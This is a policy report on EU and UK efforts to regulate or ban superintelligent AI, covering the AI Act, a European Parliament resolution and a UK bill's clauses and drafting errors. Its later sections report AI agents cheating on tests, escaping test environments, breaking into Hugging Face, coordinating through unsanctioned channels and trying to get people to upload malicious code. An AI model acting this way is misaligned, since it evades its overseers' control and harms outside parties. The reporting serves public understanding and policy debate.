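The summit took place that November, though Britain hosted it. The promise about the AI Act was harder to keep. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The final deal in December still included binding duties. The letter probably changed little,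 since its signatories were already writing the law. But they endorsed binding rules for powerful AI and then enacted them, which no group of British or Canadian signatories has done.

### How the AI Act treats the most capable models

The Act has a stricter tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at or near the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications.

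Training a typical language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

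Compute is only a proxy for danger, so the Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify it, and can change the threshold. Otherwise, better training methods could let a developer build a dangerous model without crossing it.

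All developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those in the stricter tier must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack

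These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of human control. They also commit to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This resembles a conditional moratorium, except that the developer decides whether it applies.

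Some of the Act's negotiators complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, that a draft of the code would make it optional to assess some risks to democracy and fundamental rights (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). At least seven of the twelve signatories from 2023 also signed this letter, including two who had left the Parliament by then.

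The Commission proposed a simplification package, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and it was in force by October 2026. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission's proposal did not change the compute threshold, the duties on the largest models or the date of enforcement.

### Why the Act does not prohibit superintelligence

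The AI Act does not require developers to get permission before training a model, no matter how capable it is. The Act generally exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, and it exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. A company that built a superintelligent system and kept it for its own research might therefore fall outside the rules altogether, which is a serious gap if such a system could be dangerous before release.

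If the company sold the system in Europe, it would have to evaluate the system, reduce the risks and report incidents. The Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw a model that posed a serious systemic risk. But this power, like the one in Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment, applies after a system has been built. The regime is binding regulation without a ban or licensing. The developer does the testing, and no regulator has to approve the result.

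Article 5 of the Act already bans some AI practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. During the omnibus talks, MEPs pressed for a further ban on apps that make nude images of real people without their consent. MEPs who wanted to prohibit superintelligence could press for a ban in the same way the next time the Commission reopens the Act.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

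In September 2025 several MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines (Euronews, 2025), a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly on the 22nd. Its signatories ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions, or "red lines", for AI, with robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

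The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. They offer examples but do not endorse any of them. Some have little to do with superintelligence, such as bans on AI controlling the launch of nuclear weapons or carrying out mass surveillance. Others are more closely related, including a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. ControlAI defines superintelligence partly by its ability to escape human oversight, so a treaty with that clause would cover much of what the group wants to ban.

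However, the legislators did not have to choose among the examples. An MEP who wants only a treaty on nuclear command could have signed alongside one who wants to stop superintelligence. Their signatures show support for binding international prohibitions of some kind. That commitment is stronger than the British campaign statement because it calls for international prohibitions, but it is vaguer about what they would cover.

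The legislators below include those named on the front page of the campaign's website and in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. The table gives their positions when they signed and leaves out two British peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones.

| Legislator | Legislature | Party or political group | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei | European Parliament | Socialists and Democrats | Italy |
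| Matthias Ecke | European Parliament | Socialists and Democrats | Germany |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | European Parliament | Greens/European Free Alliance | Germany |
| David Cormand | European Parliament | Greens/European Free Alliance | France |
| Anna Strolenberg | European Parliament | Greens/European Free Alliance | Netherlands |
| Reinier van Lanschot | European Parliament | Greens/European Free Alliance | Netherlands |
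| Michael McNamara | European Parliament | Renew Europe | Ireland |
| Christophe Gomart | European Parliament | The Republicans (EPP) | France |
| Anna Ascani | Chamber of Deputies | Democratic Party | Italy |
| Jan Riise | Riksdag | Green Party | Sweden |

The eight MEPs make up about 1% of the Parliament, far below the 7% of British MPs who signed ControlAI's statement. However, the organisers of the statement the MEPs signed were seeking prominent people around the world rather than canvassing one legislature. Half of the eight sit with the Greens, and Gomart, a retired general who once ran French military intelligence, is the only one from the centre right. Five of the MEPs appear close together at the end of the list, after hundreds of academics, engineers and students, so somebody may have recruited them separately after the launch.

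Governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories wanted by early December 2026, with less than a month of their deadline left.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is a better test of support for a ban than the Red Lines call, because everyone who signed it called for a conditional prohibition. It is unclear how many sitting European legislators signed it. Supporting the Red Lines call doesn't establish that a legislator supports a ban, even for MEPs who have spoken about losing control of AI.

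### From talk of a moratorium to talk of a treaty

At a meeting in the European Parliament on 23 February 2026, PauseAI asked MEPs for a pause. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, argued that the AI Act was not designed to deal with a race to build superintelligence. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes the response as agreement on the risks, which seems fair. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the EPP, warned that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace of development. Benifei called loss of control a real threat.

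They agreed less in their remarks about the remedy. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, said that political momentum was gathering "towards a moratorium on AI development", but that is not a commitment to vote for one. Victor Negrescu, a Romanian Socialist and a vice-president of the Parliament, favoured a global approach and thought that Europe could still influence how the world governs AI.

Fournes argued that Europe might matter even though it trains few of the leading models. The chips that AI developers need are made with lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. That gives Europe leverage, but chipmakers use the same machines to make processors for phones, cars and servers. Withholding them would harm much of the world economy as well as AI laboratories, and the United States could retaliate. The threat to withhold them would be more useful for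 enforcing a treaty that the major powers had already joined than for forcing them to join one.

By the autumn MEPs were talking mostly about treaties. In Euronews' *EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'* (2026), Benifei told viewers that they "need to be worried" about AI. The next day, 16 September, von der Leyen told MEPs that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Companies had already proposed this pacing themselves. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, thought the offer was not enough. She told the Parliament that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

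Geese was speaking in a debate on global AI governance on 22 October. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported broad support for cooperation with the United States and China, and two fairly concrete proposals. Lagodinsky wanted to bind both countries with a "strategic AI restraint treaty" similar to arms control agreements. He proposed building it on the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code for developers in 2023. This would require making the code compulsory and including China, which is not a G7 member.

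Axel Voss, a German conservative who had signed the 2023 letter, proposed a testing regime with international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market, incident reports and liability for harm. The nuclear agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. AI inspectors would need an equally clear rule to check against, but in the remarks Soares reports, neither Voss nor Lagodinsky suggested a capability or an amount of computing power at which development should stop.

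Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Voss's own group, objected to the whole direction of the debate. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fell behind, and argued that Europe must lead in building AI if it wants to shape the rules. She has a point about influence, since countries with leading companies have more to offer in negotiations. Her objection is weaker against rules for the very largest models, which apply to anyone who sells in the EU and so fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. Kokalari had led the Parliament's work on the omnibus with McNamara, who urged MEPs to talk to China.

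Other MEPs raise competition in AI because they want Europe to catch up. In June 2026 the *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), published on the website of the Italian MEP Dario Tamburrano, asked the Parliament's leaders to set up a permanent committee on AI and robotics. It describes a race towards artificial general intelligence and "eventually artificial superintelligence", and laments that Europe lags in investment and infrastructure. Although the passage mentions superintelligence, it does not call for limits on it.

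The most specific domestic demand in October was for the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help people claim compensation for harm from AI, which the Commission had withdrawn. Lawmakers had already asked the Commission to revive it, and Commissioner Jozef Síkela had replied by blaming reluctance among national governments. Benifei told Tech Policy Press that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims. A liability law would be binding and might make developers more careful, but compensation would be of little use if a disaster left no survivors.

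### The resolution of November 2026

On 12 November the Parliament passed a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed the idea in October.

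This is the most formal step that European legislators are known to have taken towards an international limit, and it had far more support than any open letter. But the vote does not show that 405 MEPs support a ban on superintelligence, because members voted on the text as a whole. The agreement was one item in a long text about AI in EU institutions, which also dealt with electoral law, European technology and a new office to advise the Parliament's committees. The newspaper's summary describes the agreement as covering "technologies with global security and societal implications" and does not mention superintelligence.

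The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an odd model for a ban, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, on a promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members give up the right to acquire them. A literal copy for AI would let the United States and China continue development while Europe agreed not to start. MEPs presumably had the treaty's inspections and near-universal membership in mind, but negotiators would have to decide early whether the leading countries could keep what they have.

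The resolution does not bind the Commission or national governments. It would become a formal negotiating position only if governments in the Council authorised talks.

### The Council of Europe and national parliaments

Europe already has one binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The European Parliament approved the EU's participation in the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Countries that join must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must also consider whether particular uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose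 one. The convention sets no limit on how capable a system may be.

The known endorsements in national parliaments come from individual members. Ascani and Riise signed the Red Lines call. Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag, is the only legislator ControlAI names as a supporter of its German campaign statement. The German statement, unlike the British one, calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so Mieves has committed more clearly to a ban than the MEPs who signed the Red Lines call.

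However, the statement Mieves supported still reads "Canada should negotiate" after a sentence about protecting Germans, because ControlAI adapted it from its Canadian campaign. The same page invites members of the House of Lords to add their names. These errors hardly affect what Mieves meant, but they suggest that the German campaign was at a very early stage. A single supporter from one party is also little evidence of wider support in the Bundestag.

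MEPs do not appear to have sent a joint letter demanding a ban on superintelligence, as British parliamentarians did in September 2026. They may not have been asked. In a March 2026 account of ControlAI's work, Andrea Miotti mentions no campaign in the European Parliament comparable to the British one.

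## The UK bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the emergency shutdown amendment, introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had published a full draft the day before. A bill has to specify what it would make illegal, which the Canadian and European politicians who called for international limits on AI did not have to do. The draft's 42 clauses go well beyond superintelligence and would criminalise some research that AI companies already do, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

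### How the bill reached the Commons

Sobel had been asking for a law since at least December 2025. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to keep its manifesto promise and called for rules to steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. ControlAI was looking for parliamentarians to table its own bill, and the actor Stephen Fry had endorsed the idea on its website. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the drafting and describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

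In July, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing looked for ways to cheat, escaped the test environment and broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face to steal information they needed. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel cited this as the first known case of an AI system hacking a company by itself. He still wanted the shutdown power he had proposed in March, but doubted that it would work on a system more capable than the engineers and security services watching it. He conceded that a bill might not produce an international agreement on its own, but expected it to make ministers face the threat.

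On 4 September, the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for an update on the OpenAI incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Four days later, Sobel had ten minutes to present his motion. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it after Treasury questions, an urgent question about the Falkland Islands, and ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety.

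Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He praised AI's promise for science, medicine and prosperity, but argued that superintelligence would be an independent entity that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. He said that if a company built it in Britain, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* also quotes his appeal to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union.

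These are forecasts, though Sobel stated them as facts. In the PoliticsHome article he supported his caution by citing Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. The speech offered weaker evidence. In it, Sobel said that the heads of AI companies put the chance of superintelligence ending all human life at 10 to 25%, but such figures are personal guesses. A columnist for UnHerd (2026) quoted the claim and replied that humanity had survived plagues, volcanoes and ice ages, so even a superintelligent AI seemed unlikely to kill everyone. The draft bill is concerned with damage to national security, so it does not depend on who is right about extinction.

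### The published draft and the bill before Parliament

Stan reported that the bill is called the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in Parliament and that its second reading is scheduled for 13 November. ControlAI called its text the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and most of the press used that name. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) carried the draft on 7 September.

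Parallel Parliament cautions that a private member's bill at this stage may have no full text. Another from the same session, UK Parliament's *Regulatory Impact Assessments Bill*, appeared with a notice that it had no publications yet, which often happens before drafting is complete.

MPs let Sobel bring in his bill without considering or approving ControlAI's 42 clauses. The bill's stated purpose, to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", matches the opening of ControlAI's draft apart from a comma. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition that differs from ControlAI's by one word, with "capability" instead of "capabilities". That could be a late revision or a slip, and it does not change the meaning, but a version printed for debate could differ in substance.

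### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously harm national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence.

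This definition resembles the description of the danger in Sobel's shutdown amendment but names the institutions at risk. It also addresses Lord Tarassenko's point about narrow systems such as AlphaFold. AlphaFold cannot defeat the army, so it is not superintelligent under the draft.

Ministers told peers in January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was, according to Westminster Brief. The bill's definition avoids the dispute about intelligence but has other problems. The word "can" is hard to apply because nobody could safely test whether a system is able to overpower the armed forces, so an inspector or a jury would have to infer it from smaller tests. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. If one is enough, adaptive malware that reliably evades the police might qualify, provided it could do enough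 damage.

A system also counts as a superintelligence because of what it can do, even if it has always obeyed its owners. That makes sense if, as ControlAI believes, nobody could keep such a system under control. Someone who thinks control is possible would object that the drafters have simply assumed it isn't. They at least apply the rule consistently, since clause 11 binds the Crown and so stops the government from building a superintelligence too.

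Prosecutors would seldom need to settle any of this. The main offences cover work designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, and the drafters list what facilitating includes. Most of the draft's practical effect comes from that list, which is based on precursors.

### Three kinds of precursor

A precursor is a resource, an AI capability or a research objective that the drafters regard as a step towards superintelligence. The home secretary would list each one in regulations.

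| Precursor | Meaning in the draft | What the home secretary must list | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable, essential input to building superintelligence | Compute, meaning capacity on chips made or set up for AI | Monitor it, with no limit on the amount |
| Skill | An AI capability that suggests superintelligence is closer as it improves | Cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Restrict improvement |
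| Accelerant | A research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Prohibit work towards it |

An AI system counts as having one of the skills only if it can use that skill with no meaningful human control over the important steps. A model that explains a software flaw to a human hacker does not have the cyberattack skill, but an agent that finds a way in and uses it does. For manipulation, the system must be able to get people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. This definition excludes opinions and other expression protected by the European Convention on Human Rights.

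Some of the bill's wording probably covers more than its drafters intended. A system has the financial skill if it can independently control assets or earn enough revenue to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". A successful automated trading program might meet that description, though people don't fear that trading software will seize power.

The bill would make automated AI research a crime only when the AI acts with "material autonomy". This means that the system determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. AI agents could still do a great deal of research as long as people approved the plan in advance. A laboratory could comply by having an engineer click "approve" every morning without much thought, because the bill does not specify how careful the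 approval must be.

The Act would take effect three months after becoming law, but it sets no deadline for the home secretary to list compute, the four skills or automated research. The precursor clauses would have nothing to apply to until the home secretary listed at least one of them.

### Intention, recklessness and a presumption

Clause 7 creates two offences of development. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Facilitating includes activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so a researcher who deliberately makes a model much better at independent hacking commits this offence even if they do not want to build superintelligence. It is no defence that the researcher had good motives, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research.

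The second offence is recklessness, and clause 8 sets out how a court would decide it.

1. Somebody's activities must have carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. The court presumes that risk if the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were materially connected with one.
2. The person must also have failed to consider the risk properly, or gone ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

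The presumption settles only the first point, so a company could still argue that it behaved reasonably. But the bill has no provision for rebutting the presumption. The neighbouring rule, by contrast, treats ignoring the official precautions as evidence of recklessness only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". A court might well read the presumption as rebuttable too. The drafters should have made clear whether it is, because the offence carries life imprisonment.

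An improvement is "material" if an expert in testing AI would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity for that skill. The government may set tests and thresholds, but they would not be conclusive. This gives the law some room to keep up with new methods, but a laboratory could finish a training run unsure whether it had committed a crime. Clause 23 provides for ministers to set up a self-reporting scheme for accidental breaches.

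The official precautions, in clause 13, would cover the training process. Developers would have to filter out data that teaches the forbidden skills, avoid rewarding those skills, and manage other abilities liable to spill over into them. Spillover is hard to avoid because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit, so almost any improvement in an AI's ability to program may also improve its ability to hack. The bill would limit the burden on developers by requiring precautions to be proportionate and ministers to justify them in a published assessment every six months.

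The bill makes it a separate offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. This offence does not cover a system that only has strong precursor skills, so British companies could buy such a model from abroad even though training it in Britain would be a crime.

### Customer registers, inspectors and penalties

Clause 12 of the draft focuses on identifying who has computing power. The draft does not cap that power, unlike laws that attach duties to models above a threshold. The home secretary would designate suppliers of AI compute, starting with the largest. Each would keep a register of who its customers are, how much compute they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what they use it for. Suppliers would hand over the register on request and report regularly on any customer with more than a set share of their capacity. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report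 any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Banks already do something similar to detect money laundering.

Inspectors could enter business premises, examine systems and test models themselves. They could bar the company from watching or recording a test, presumably to stop it training its models to pass. A suspension notice could halt the work if the home secretary believed that someone was likely to break the law and add to the risk of superintelligence. An emergency direction could go further, because the company need not have done anything wrong. It would last up to six months and could be renewed. Sobel's earlier amendment would have let operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the draft bill provides no special right of appeal, which leaves them with ordinary judicial review.

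Individuals who break the main prohibitions would face up to life in prison. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continued, a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. A company with an annual turnover of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day. The maximum under the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models is 3% of annual turnover. A bill introduced in the US Congress the same month would make companies liable to the "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

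On conviction, the court would also order the forfeiture of models, training data, code and hardware used in or produced by building a superintelligence. It would then order their destruction unless investigators needed them as evidence. Destroying every copy of the model makes sense if the model itself is dangerous, but the order would be hard to carry out if someone had already taken a copy abroad.

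Under Clause 22, anyone who takes part in another person's offence would also be guilty of it. To avoid liability, an engineer would have to show that he or she acted without intent, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to stay clear. When sentencing, the court would have to consider how much control the offender had, which should count against executives more than junior staff.

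### A laboratory that improves hacking and automates research

Suppose ministers have made all the regulations the draft requires, and a laboratory in Britain trains a model that turns out to be much better than its predecessor at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The laboratory then uses AI agents to design the next model.

| What the laboratory does | Clauses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
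| Rents AI chips in a British data centre | 4, 12 | Legal, but a designated supplier records the customer, the amount and the known purpose |
| Trains the model on hacking tasks to make it a better attacker | 7 | Intentional development offence |
| Trains it on ordinary programming, and hacking improves as a side effect | 7, 8, 13 | Court presumes a substantial risk; the verdict depends on the laboratory's precautions and judgement |
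| Has agents propose designs, which engineers approve before each stage | 6 | Probably legal |
| Lets agents choose and run experiments, and reviews the results afterwards | 6, 7, 14 | Offence, even if the next model is never finished |
| Sells access to the model | 9 | No separate offence unless the model is itself superintelligent |

It is unclear whether a court could order forfeiture in this case. It can seize only items connected with a superintelligent system, and this laboratory's model is probably nowhere near one. A defence lawyer would argue that there is nothing to forfeit. The prosecution would answer that Parliament can't have meant to punish the work and return the model. The drafters could settle the point by naming precursor work in clause 17.

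Leading laboratories already do much of what is in the table. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, describe Mythos as superhuman at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and note that developers now use AI for most software tasks, including, at AI companies, building the next models. By October, agents from American laboratories had also reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

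If this bill had been law and Anthropic had trained Mythos in Britain, restricting who could use the finished system would not have protected the company, because the draft treats the training as the offence. When judging recklessness, a court could not give credit for extra precautions that manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. Laboratories would have to change how they choose training data and rewards, and their engineers would have to approve research plans that they may now only review.

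Opponents can fairly say that the bill is presented as a ban on a future technology but would restrict much current research. Supporters can reply that a ban that waited for a finished superintelligence would come too late. Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on how far current models are from the systems Sobel fears. The harm to cyber security is harder to dismiss, because defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anyone charged with intentional development could not use benefits of any kind as a defence.

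Another objection comes from ControlAI's own leaders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. They favour national bans on superintelligence but argue that no country should give up the precursors to superintelligence on its own, because those precursors have military, scientific and economic uses. They want restrictions on precursors to begin only once enough countries have joined an agreement. Under the British draft, restrictions on skills and automated research could begin within months, whatever other countries did.

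The two positions are somewhat closer than they look. Leahy and Alfour were writing about data centres in the United States, and the British draft lets data centres expand. Alfour had also told Canadian MPs that automated AI research without human oversight has few other uses, so a country loses less by stopping it. That argument does not apply to cyberattack skills, which Leahy and Alfour treat as strategically valuable.

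### Companies that move abroad

A company that cannot do this research in Britain could do it somewhere else. Leahy and Alfour make the same point against banning data centres in America, which they think would lead companies to move their work to places such as the United Arab Emirates. Under clause 38 of the British draft, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom is not an offence. The draft would probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless a substantial part of the work took place in Britain.

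A company could not avoid the ban just by moving its computers abroad. Under the bill, an activity takes place in Britain if a substantial part of its "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" does. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a training run that its London staff designed and directed on American servers could still fall under the ban. The company would have to move those staff as well, which would be slower and more expensive than moving computers but possible for a business of that size.

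A copyright claim can depend on where a model was trained. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the case after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain. Breese recounts the case while examining a claim by Narayan, the AI minister, that copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already amount to a ban on superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told her that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who copies without a licence risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, whereas under the draft bill the state would prosecute offenders.

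To address relocation, clause 32 would oblige the home secretary to seek a treaty establishing a worldwide prohibition, with inspections to check compliance and measures to induce other countries to join. Britain would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually on progress. Because Parliament can't compel the United States or China to agree, the duty is only to try, and a government that held the meetings without making progress would still have obeyed the law.

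Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should first ban superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states, because no government gains from a technology that nobody can control. Browne signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional prohibition in 2025, so unlike most of ControlAI's signatories, he had already backed more than regulation. He was retiring from the Lords by the time the article appeared.

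A British ban would remove the danger of a superintelligence built in Britain, the danger Sobel emphasised in his speech. It would do little about one built in California, which Browne accepts would also threaten Britain. The case for legislating first therefore rests mostly on the hope that other countries will follow. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day of the speech, that ministers would not support the bill, so Britain was unlikely to find out soon whether they would.

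### Mistakes in the draft

For a text that would send people to prison for life, the published draft has a surprising number of wrong cross-references.

| Clause | What it refers to | What the drafters presumably meant |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Itself, in explaining "material autonomy" | 6(2), on automated AI research |
| 6(5) | Itself, in requiring Parliament's approval for regulations | 6(4), the power to add accelerants |
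| 18 and 25(2) | An offence under 14(1) | 14, which has no numbered subsections |
| 20(1) | An offence under 13(7) | 13(9), on ignoring precautions |
| 25(2) | Suppliers' duties under 12(9) | 12(10), the duty to report suspicions |
| 34(3) | A definition in 36 | The definition in 35(8) |

The two incorrect cross-references in clause 6 are probably the result of a line of formatting lost after the lawyers had finished. The instruction to list automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the opening definition, where it makes no grammatical sense. If it is moved to its own subsection, as in the matching clause on skills, every later subsection number goes up by one and both references become correct.

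The mistake in clause 20 matters more. It ties the fine for ignoring safety precautions to clause 13(7), which is the home secretary's duty to review an assessment. Read literally, the fine applies to no offence that a company could commit. British courts can correct an obvious slip in a statute, but they are more cautious about doing so in criminal law. All these mistakes suggest that nobody checked the published copy as carefully as a bill with such penalties should be checked, but an MP or a committee could fix them in an afternoon, and they are a poor reason to reject the policy.

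Clause 24 needs to be redrafted as well as renumbered. It would give whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, on enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3, so an engineer who reported an illegal project from the inside could still be prosecuted for having worked on it.

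## The letter to the prime minister and the government's answer, September to December 2026

On 11 September 2026, three days after Alex Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. Ministers had already said they would not support it. By early December the government still had not backed a ban, although Burnham was by then warning that AI could outrun human control.

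### The requests and the people behind them

ControlAI published the letter. According to Stan, the signatories asked Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. They also wanted Britain to assemble a "coalition of the willing" against what they regarded as a threat to national and international security.

Signatories of ControlAI's campaign statement called for binding regulation. Everyone who signed this letter went further and endorsed a ban, because the bill's declared purpose is to prohibit superintelligence. They did not necessarily endorse every clause of ControlAI's draft; for example, a signatory could want a ban and still think life imprisonment too harsh for reckless research.

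The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians. Stan does not count them by party or by House, but the SNP signatories must be MPs because the party has no peers.

| Signatory | House | Party or group | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McDonnell | Commons | Labour | Former shadow chancellor |
| Lord Goldsmith | Lords | Conservative | Former minister |
| Lord Butler | Lords | Crossbench | Former head of the civil service |
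| Baroness Foster | Lords | Non-affiliated | Former first minister of Northern Ireland |
| Baroness Benjamin | Lords | Liberal Democrat | Broadcaster |

Four of the five people in the table are peers, but journalists pick out famous people, so the table is weak evidence of the balance between the Houses. All except Benjamin are known to have signed the campaign statement as well.

Fifteen of the signatories, roughly one in five, were former government ministers. They know how hard it is to get a bill through Parliament, and they asked for this one anyway, although they no longer had to defend a government's position.

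The signatories made up about 5% of the 1,417 members of the two Houses. ControlAI's statement had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so the letter attracted at least three-quarters as many for a far stronger demand. That is better than expected, given how vague the statement was. But a government with about 400 MPs can easily ignore 70 parliamentarians, many of whom sit in other parties or in the Lords.

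### Why ministers refused

Ministers told the press on 8 September that the bill was not the "right approach". Figueiredo reported that they were still "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The day before, the AI minister had set out much of the reasoning for this position in a written statement to MPs. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

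The incidents happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels they were never meant to have. Some agents tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

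Narayan said that these incidents had all arisen in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some agents had been given impossible tasks, and some had reached the real internet but treated it as part of a simulation. He argued that existing security practices and proper monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, so the remedy was better controls. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider whether security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code needed stronger protections for autonomous systems, but he did not propose a ban or an AI bill.

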